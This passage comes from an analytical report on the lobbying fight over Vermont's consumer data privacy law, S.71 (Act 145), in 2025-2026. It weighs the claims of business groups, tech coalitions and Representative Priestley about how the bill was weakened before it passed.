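The claim that the rules were untested is weaker. In 2025, according to New England Public Media, businesses argued that no state or federal law limited data collection to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate". But California's privacy law used that phrase, and Maryland had enacted a rule very close to Vermont's in 2024. Diamond had a stronger point when he said that businesses did not know where the "clear lines" were, because courts had not yet drawn them. An accountant could still object to the provisions that might apply to accountants, but these closely match Connecticut's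 2025 amendments.

Nonprofits also objected that the House draft exempted only a few kinds of nonprofit, while the Senate's version of S.71 exempted most. Priestley replied that large national charities use the same tracking tools as businesses and share donor lists, so tax status is a poor guide to risk. She said the 35,000-consumer threshold would exempt small community groups. Under the April draft, however, the threshold would not have exempted groups that handled sensitive data. A food pantry that recorded its clients' immigration status, for example, might have had to comply.

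In *Testimony*, Peterson (2026), a Vermont software engineer, argued that data minimization saves businesses money because they have less data to store and less to lose in a breach. This is true of storage and security, but it does not help a shop mainly worried about losing customers. Priestley compromised on some wording, offering to remove "philosophical beliefs" from the definition of sensitive data after Sullivan and Diamond complained that no one had defined the term.

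### The Kids Code and free speech

NetChoice's main objection to H.121 was constitutional. Szabo (2024), in *Request for Veto*, argued that a website cannot give minors special protection without knowing which users are minors, so it would have to check everyone's age, probably with government identification. Adults could then no longer browse anonymously, and websites would collect sensitive documents that criminals might steal.

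CCIA similarly argued that companies would see no safer way to comply than checking ages, though it accepted that the bill did not explicitly require this. Both groups asked Scott to wait for the courts to rule on similar laws, and this became one of his reasons for vetoing the bill. Priestley told VTDigger that supporters followed those lawsuits when they wrote the 2025 version. Scott signed it, so he evidently thought they had reduced the risk enough.

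### Do Vermont businesses speak for themselves?

The Vermont Chamber says Priestley's account leaves out the people who would have to obey her bills. Its *Data Privacy* describes the affected businesses as local retailers, manufacturers, tourism companies and nonprofits, and notes that more than 100 businesses and organisations signed a letter in 2026. The Chamber also says it wants a privacy law. New England Public Media reported that Megan Sullivan, the Chamber's vice president, called this "a challenging position to be in" because the group was asking the state to regulate its own members.

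Legislators have found it hard to tell local concerns from national ones. Senator Wendy Harrison, a Democrat whose committee handled S.71 in 2025, told VTDigger that there were "all these different levels of industry". She said it was more helpful to know how a bill would affect "actual Vermont businesses".

Details that only a firm could supply are one sign that a concern is its own. Hall told senators that most of his store's sales came through its website, that printing and postage had made catalogues hard to run at a profit, and that several competitors had gone bankrupt. He could tell from his own business, without hearing it from Google, that digital advertising mattered. Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Lawmakers race to finish data privacy bill amid outcry from businesses* that the Vermont Medical Society complained that year that doctors already had to follow federal health privacy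 rules. A tech company would have little reason to write that objection for the society.

A commentary that 27 businesses published in VTDigger in 2025 has no such detail. The signers included an excavation company, a trucking firm and a plumber whose business is listed twice. They praised the "New England model" and warned of vague language and lawsuits, but did not say what any of them did with customers' data. Their arguments and some of their wording closely resemble *Protecting Privacy Without Hurting Vermont* (2025), an op-ed by 18 Vermont organisations that Sullivan had submitted to the legislature. The businesses probably signed a text that someone else had drafted, most likely a Vermont trade group.

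They may still have agreed with it. A plumber with no time to study a long privacy bill may reasonably trust a trade association to do so. Another signer, Faraday, uses data to predict how consumers will behave, so it had an obvious interest of its own.

Another test is whether a group changes its position when the bill changes. The House draft of April 2026 had no private right of action, which EPIC (2026) called a "massive concession", yet the Chamber still opposed it. The Chamber had already objected to the bill's definitions in 2025, so it did not invent a new complaint after the private right of action was removed. Priestley's supporters might still see its continued opposition as proof that nothing would satisfy the industry.

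Priestley also has the support of local business owners. Adamczyk, Noyes and colleagues, who own five small businesses, accused some Vermont trade associations of aligning with Big Tech. They call Priestley "our state representative", which suggests they are her constituents. Like the 27 businesses, they write little about their own use of data.

### How Andrew Kingman works

Kingman is the SPSC's lawyer and the president of Mariner Strategies, a policy law firm. He works on privacy in all 50 states, according to *Andrew Kingman*, his profile from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Priestley's letter cites POLITICO's September 2024 profile of him, "The man quietly rewriting American privacy law".

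His letter on H.121 illustrates his approach. He reminded the committee that the coalition had worked with Vermont on student privacy and data breaches. He then identified three provisions, explained how each could backfire and offered to help fix them. He supported requiring consent before a company uses sensitive data, but wanted the private right of action removed and asked Vermont to keep its law close to Connecticut's and Colorado's.

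Part-time legislators can benefit from this kind of help, and even Priestley's side has accepted some of it. She wrote that the House adopted California's standard for data minimization in May 2026 in response to concerns from the SPSC and the Chamber. In the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's lobbying register, the SPSC describes its work as providing expertise to policymakers who want stronger privacy laws. That is true, but it leaves out changes like the ones Zolnikov had to reverse in Montana.

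Lobbyists who work in many states also reuse their material. Kingman wrote of 14 years' experience with an Illinois law that was by then more than 15 years old, so he probably wrote the passage a couple of years earlier. Szabo's letter has a section on protecting children online that recommends teaching citizens how to spot false statements about elections.

The associations overlap too. Priestley's list of SPSC members includes Amazon, Google and Meta, along with two trade associations, NetChoice and the Interactive Advertising Bureau. NetChoice sent Scott its own veto request, and the Bureau signed the advertising associations' request. This supports Love's complaint that a few companies can make the same request under several names.

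### The charge against Priestley's allies

The Chamber makes a similar accusation against Priestley. It says that People vs Big Tech relies on "coordinated advocacy networks" and has attacked Vermont businesses that acted in good faith. It also says that out-of-state lawyers, consultants and advocacy groups are at the centre of the campaign and would benefit "financially and politically" from a law no other state has.

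National groups have certainly helped with both privacy and AI policy. EPIC and Consumer Reports testified for Priestley's side, and advocacy groups urged Scott to sign the privacy bill in EPIC's *Sign H. 121, the Vermont Data Privacy Act* (2024). At a 2026 hearing, Priestley said that Marcotte had asked for work on standard definitions with groups such as the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws (Golden Dome VT, 2026). She had also admitted that an outside organisation largely drafted her 2024 AI liability bill.

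The Chamber offers less support for its claim about money. It does not name the lawyers or explain how they would profit. Some might have earned fees from a private right of action, but the House draft did not contain one when the campaign began defending the draft. The Chamber feared that the provision would return. Advocacy groups could gain influence from a strong law, which is a fair point about their motives.

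The counter-charge is a good answer to anyone who objects to outsiders shaping Vermont law, since both sides brought them in, but a weaker one to Priestley's complaint that tech companies let other groups speak for them. EPIC and Consumer Reports argued for her bills under their own names. In California, Google sent small businesses a petition under C3's name.

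## What happened when the two sides fought over the 2026 privacy bill?

The Senate passed S.71 by a vote of 29–0 in the weaker form that business groups preferred, and the bill reached Priestley's committee in April 2025. That June, she told New England Public Media (2025) that Vermont would lack the leverage to pass the best bill unless residents and businesses "jump in to help us". To recruit them, she and allies including Zach Tomanelli of VPIRG held People vs Big Tech town halls in ten Vermont communities during the fall and winter.

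### Draft 2.3 and the rival letters

The committee began work on its own version, draft 2.3, on April 24, 2026. The draft had strong data minimization rules and a ban on selling sensitive data. EPIC supported it even though it had no private right of action. Over the four days from April 28, the committee heard 38 witnesses, according to the lists on the Vermont Legislature's *S.71 (Act 145)* (2026) page. They included EPIC's deputy director and the SPSC's Andrew Kingman, as well as James Maroney, the state senator who led the work on Connecticut's privacy law.

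On April 30, more than 100 Vermont businesses and professional associations published a letter against the House draft. They wrote that it went "beyond regional norms" and would "unreasonably limit e-commerce", Wells-Spackman reported. The next day, several lobbyists told the committee that the Senate's version was a better place to start.

People vs Big Tech answered on May 6 with a letter from more than 1,400 Vermonters, who asked the committee to pass draft 2.3 without weakening it. Their central claim, quoted in Vermont Business Magazine's *People vs Big Tech* (2026), was that "a bad privacy bill is worse than no privacy bill." They expected lobbyists to cite a weak law for years as proof that Vermont had already dealt with privacy. They pointed out that Connecticut's attorney general had found serious gaps in the law that business groups wanted Vermont to copy.

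More than 100 businesses signed this letter too, so counting business signatures does not show which side spoke for Vermont firms. Both letters came from organised campaigns, so they are better evidence of organisation than of general opinion. But the business letter had more political weight. Marcotte, the committee's chair, said it "carries a lot of weight with the governor, as it does with us".

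### Draft 3.3 and the Connecticut comparison

The committee's next major version, draft 3.3 of May 8, softened the data minimization requirement to match California's standard, but it also let individuals sue the largest companies, as the Chamber had feared.

On May 12 the SPSC sent the committee a table comparing Vermont's draft with Connecticut's law. Each of its 48 rows stated a principle that the coalition attributed to a national consensus, then marked each state's text with a cross or a tick. Vermont got a cross in every row and Connecticut got a tick. Much of the "consensus" paraphrased Connecticut's law, so that law was almost certain to score well. For example, one row required companies to limit data collection to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes they disclosed. Among laws of this type, only Connecticut's used that wording, according to *Perseverance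 Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that tech companies help fund.

The legislature's website listed the table under the name of Maggie Lenz, who had testified on May 1 as a lobbyist for the Vermont Retail & Grocers Association. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that national and local lobbies worked together, although a Vermont lobbyist may simply have represented both groups.

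Priestley replied on May 15 in her own name, not the committee's. She called the table "a thinly-veiled attempt by Big Tech companies and their hired lobbyists" to sink the bill, and accused the coalition of waiting until the last moment so that nobody could rebut the table properly. That accusation was partly unfair, because draft 3.3 was only two working days old when the table arrived. But Kingman had testified on April 30, and Priestley wrote that the industry had joined working sessions before draft 2.3, so the coalition had earlier chances to object to anything draft 3.3 kept from earlier drafts.

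### Three disputed provisions

Draft 3.3 left most enforcement to the attorney general but let consumers sue companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The SPSC predicted that this would "generate class-action litigation" and that customers would pay for it through higher prices. It called the threshold an "arbitrary compliance cliff" that would encourage companies to restructure to stay below it. Priestley replied that the threshold "by definition excludes small and medium-sized businesses" and that opponents make the same complaint about every threshold.

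Her argument was stronger on local firms, because the small and mid-sized employers that business groups worried about could not have been sued under this provision. Those open to suit included SPSC members such as Amazon, Google and Target. The threshold did not address the coalition's other argument, that class actions would raise prices.

The second dispute was over sensitive data. Draft 3.3 would have let a company use such data only when this was "strictly necessary" to provide something the consumer had requested, even if the consumer consented to other uses. The SPSC called the rule "far more restrictive than the consent-based approach used in every other state" and said people would lose services they wanted, such as wellness recommendations and financial planning tools.

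Priestley pointed out that Maryland already had the same standard, so the claim about every other state was wrong. She also argued that consent means little when an app won't work without it: "There is no 'disagree' button that allows you to keep using the app."

The SPSC's examples were not very convincing. Someone who signs up for a financial planning tool has requested it, and the tool cannot work without financial data. The rule would have affected extras, such as product suggestions that a pharmacy app based on a customer's prescriptions. A customer who liked those suggestions could not have allowed them by ticking a box, which is a real drawback, but the pharmacy could have offered them as a separate service.

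The third dispute was over how precise location data must be to count as sensitive. Draft 3.3 covered data that placed a person or device within a radius of 1,850 feet, while Connecticut's law used 1,750. The SPSC warned that companies might have to treat "vacation photos and restaurant check-ins" as sensitive. Priestley replied that California also used 1,850 feet, but she offered to adopt Oregon's definition, which uses 1,750.

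The 100-foot difference mattered very little, because a restaurant check-in puts a diner at a known address, which is precise enough under either figure. The rest of the definition mattered more. Oregon's definition covers the past or present location of a person or a linked device, whereas Connecticut's covers technology that "directly identifies" where an individual is. Priestley was giving up the number but keeping Oregon's broader wording. The final law used Connecticut's number and wording.

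She offered four other compromises in the same reply, including using Connecticut's 2025 wording on targeted advertising and narrowing the definition of "processor", a company that handles data on another's behalf. The committee kept the broader definition of "processor", so the law is stronger on that point than her offer.

### Two mistakes in her reply

Priestley wrote that the SPSC had used Connecticut's original 2022 law as its benchmark, "largely ignoring" the 2025 amendments. This is wrong. The table's opening note cites the 2023 and 2025 amendments, and its rows use the amended text. For example, the table describes Connecticut as banning targeted advertising to everyone aged 13 to 17, a rule that Priestley's reply attributes to the 2025 amendments.

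A narrower criticism of the table would have been accurate. Its list of Connecticut's sensitive data leaves out transgender and nonbinary status, which Connecticut protects. The table also omits a bill banning the sale of precise location data, which Connecticut's legislature passed that same month. Connecticut was therefore moving closer to draft 3.3 while the SPSC was asking Vermont to match Connecticut. That was Priestley's best argument, and it did not depend on the mistaken claim about 2022.

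She also wrote that she was answering 49 objections. The table has only 48, because its numbering skips 7, and she answered 37 of them. Nine of those 37 were about health exemptions. She explained the exemptions in one shared reply but did not rebut the objections, saying that the committee had written the exemptions after hearing from the affected industries and could revisit them.

Some of the 11 objections Priestley left out were substantive. The SPSC complained that companies would need independent reviewers to validate their assessments of risks to sensitive data, which it said no other state's comprehensive law required. It also asked for an exemption for stockbrokers and investment advisers. The committee conceded both points. Priestley had only three days to reply, which may explain the omissions but not the figure of 49.

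### The vote on May 26

On May 26 Priestley presented the bill to the House on behalf of her committee, criticised it and voted against it. The Vermont House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2026) confirms her vote. Before the roll call, nine other members proposed restoring the ban in drafts 2.3 and 3.3 on selling sensitive data, but the House refused. It then approved the committee's text by 129 votes to 3. Chloe Tomlinson of Winooski and a member from Castleton also voted no.

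The Journal records votes and written explanations but not floor speeches. In her explanation, Priestley compared the tech lobby to the oil and tobacco lobbies. She accused it of flooding the statehouse, using local businesses as a front, threatening a veto and waiting for legislators to tire. She predicted that lobbyists would use Vermont's law to argue against stronger bills elsewhere in New England and for a weak federal one. She called the bill "a cellar floor" and urged people not to see it as a ceiling.

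Representative Duke of Burlington contradicted her, saying, "This bill is not the result of the Big Tech lobby." Another supporter, Representative Micklus of Milton, accepted that the bill was imperfect but noted that Vermonters had no protections and that legislators would have eighteen months to fix problems before it took effect.

In *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate*, the Vermont Chamber of Commerce wrote that many people thought Priestley had misrepresented her own committee's work, and that she then lobbied senators to reject the bill. The Chamber quotes none of her remarks and names nobody who objected. Any legislator may ask senators to vote no, and the Chamber lobbies senators itself. But a member who presents a bill for a committee usually supports it, so the Chamber was right that this was unusual.

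House Speaker Jill Krowinski and Marcotte defended the bill the next day in a statement published in Vermont Business Magazine's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71* (2026). Krowinski said it "puts Vermonters back in control of their own data". Marcotte said it gave businesses a New England framework and let Vermonters "opt in on whether they want their data sold". But the bill requires this opt-in only for sensitive data. A company can sell most other personal data unless the consumer opts out.

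EPIC and Consumer Reports urged senators to reject the bill. In their letter (EPIC, 2026), they called passing it "worse than passing nothing at all" because it would give Vermonters an illusion of privacy while still letting companies use data for almost any purpose they disclosed in a privacy policy. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees that the law ties data collection to disclosed purposes and lacks the stricter limits in Maryland's and California's laws. But it also ranks the law among the broadest in the country.

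EPIC's claim that the bill undermined the Kids Code is weaker, because under the bill the more protective law applies if the two conflict. The claim that the bill was worse than nothing depends on a prediction about how lobbyists will use it. Meanwhile, the law gives Vermonters rights they did not have, including the right to see and delete their data.

The Senate accepted the House's text on May 29 (FastDemocracy, *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance*, 2026), and Scott signed it on June 16. The final law met most of the SPSC's main objections. The table compares it with draft 3.3 (Vermont Legislature, *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance*, 2026) and with the Connecticut rules the SPSC wanted.

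| Point | Draft 3.3 | SPSC's request | Act 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by individuals | Against companies with over $1 billion in revenue | None | None |
| Use of sensitive data | Only if strictly necessary for a requested product or service | With consent, if reasonably necessary | With consent, if reasonably necessary |
| Sale of sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent | Allowed with consent |
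| Radius for precise location | 1,850 feet | 1,750 feet | 1,750 feet |
| Conflict with another law | More protective law prevails | Ordinary legal rules | More protective law prevails |

The coalition did not get everything it wanted. Act 145 kept the rule on conflicts, the committee's narrow exemptions for nonprofits, and its broad definition of personal data, which includes inferences that companies draw about people. The legislature also added a statement that it may consider a private right of action if the attorney general does not get enough money to enforce the law.

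### Why did the bill get weaker?

Lobbying partly explains the outcome. Apart from the legislature's own lawyers, seven people testified between May 20 and 22, when the committee was settling the text. Two represented the Chamber, one represented the securities industry, and two came from Vermont lobbying firms. The others were Tomanelli and a privacy enforcement attorney. EPIC and Consumer Reports, which had testified in April, were not on the list. Consumer Reports later called the outcome a lesson in "the brute power of the Big Tech lobby", but the witness list suggests a wider business lobby was involved. The list does not show which witnesses changed anyone's mind.

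Fear of another veto is the strongest alternative explanation. Democrats and Progressives held 17 of the 30 Senate seats, too few to override Scott without Republican votes. Edye Graning, the committee's vice chair, told Wells-Spackman around May 1 that there was time only for a bill "that the governor can get behind". She said this before the SPSC had sent its table, so the coalition did not create that limit. But the committee put a private right of action into draft 3.3 a week later, which suggests its members had not yet decided how much Scott would accept.

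Scott also allowed a private right of action in H.639, a genetic-testing law enacted that spring, which lets customers sue after giving a company 30 days to fix the problem. That law covers a single industry, so it doesn't show that he would have accepted lawsuits under a general privacy law, but it does make a veto of the $1 billion version less certain.

The veto threat and the lobbying are also hard to separate. Marcotte thought the business letter would influence Scott, and Scott had been recommending Connecticut's law since his 2024 veto.

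Jessa Barnard of the Vermont Medical Society presented objections from nearly a dozen medical groups. Those objections explain some of the changes, such as Act 145's exemption for providers who follow federal health privacy rules, which was not in draft 3.3. They do not explain the main changes, because the House could have exempted those providers without letting other companies sell sensitive data.

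Legislators were also short of time, because the session adjourned on May 29 and S.71 would have lapsed if it had not passed by then. The committee was still hearing witnesses after 7:30 on the Friday evening before the vote. The deadline favoured business groups, because they could accept having no bill. The rush fits Priestley's complaint that lobbyists wait for legislators to tire. But the industry was not solely responsible for it, since her own committee had held S.71 for more than a year and began its 2026 hearings only five weeks before adjournment.

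Scott's veto power probably ruled out the strongest version of the bill, and business lobbying probably shaped much of what was left. Priestley's account understates the governor's role. Duke's denial is also hard to accept in full, because the final text closely follows the SPSC's requests on the main disputed points.

### Town halls and lobbying advertisements

Priestley's town halls helped produce a large letter but did not save draft 2.3. People vs Big Tech planned more town halls for summer 2026. In her vote explanation, Priestley asked privacy experts to testify earlier and in larger numbers than the industry. She expected lobbying on AI to make the resources spent on S.71 "look modest".

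Scott signed another countermeasure, H.686, on lobbying advertisements, on June 17, the day after he signed S.71, according to the Vermont Legislature's *H.686 (Act 154)* (2026) page. Laura Sibilia was the lead sponsor, and Priestley was one of five cosponsors. Vermont's disclosure rules had applied only while the legislature was in session, and H.686 closed that loophole, as the sponsor explained in a hearing that Golden Dome VT transcribed.

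H.686 would have revealed little about the fight over S.71, because it covers paid advertisements, and neither the business letter nor the SPSC's table was one. Legislators also would not have learned from it who had drafted the letter.

Priestley's data broker bill, H.211, became law too, but in a weaker form. Earlier versions would have let people send a single request to all registered brokers to delete their data. The final law only requires the Secretary of State to study whether such a system is feasible.

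Act 145 does not take effect until January 1, 2028, so Priestley will have a full year as a senator to try to strengthen it first. The Chamber, which plans to stay involved, has also noted that the delay gives lawmakers time to revisit the law.
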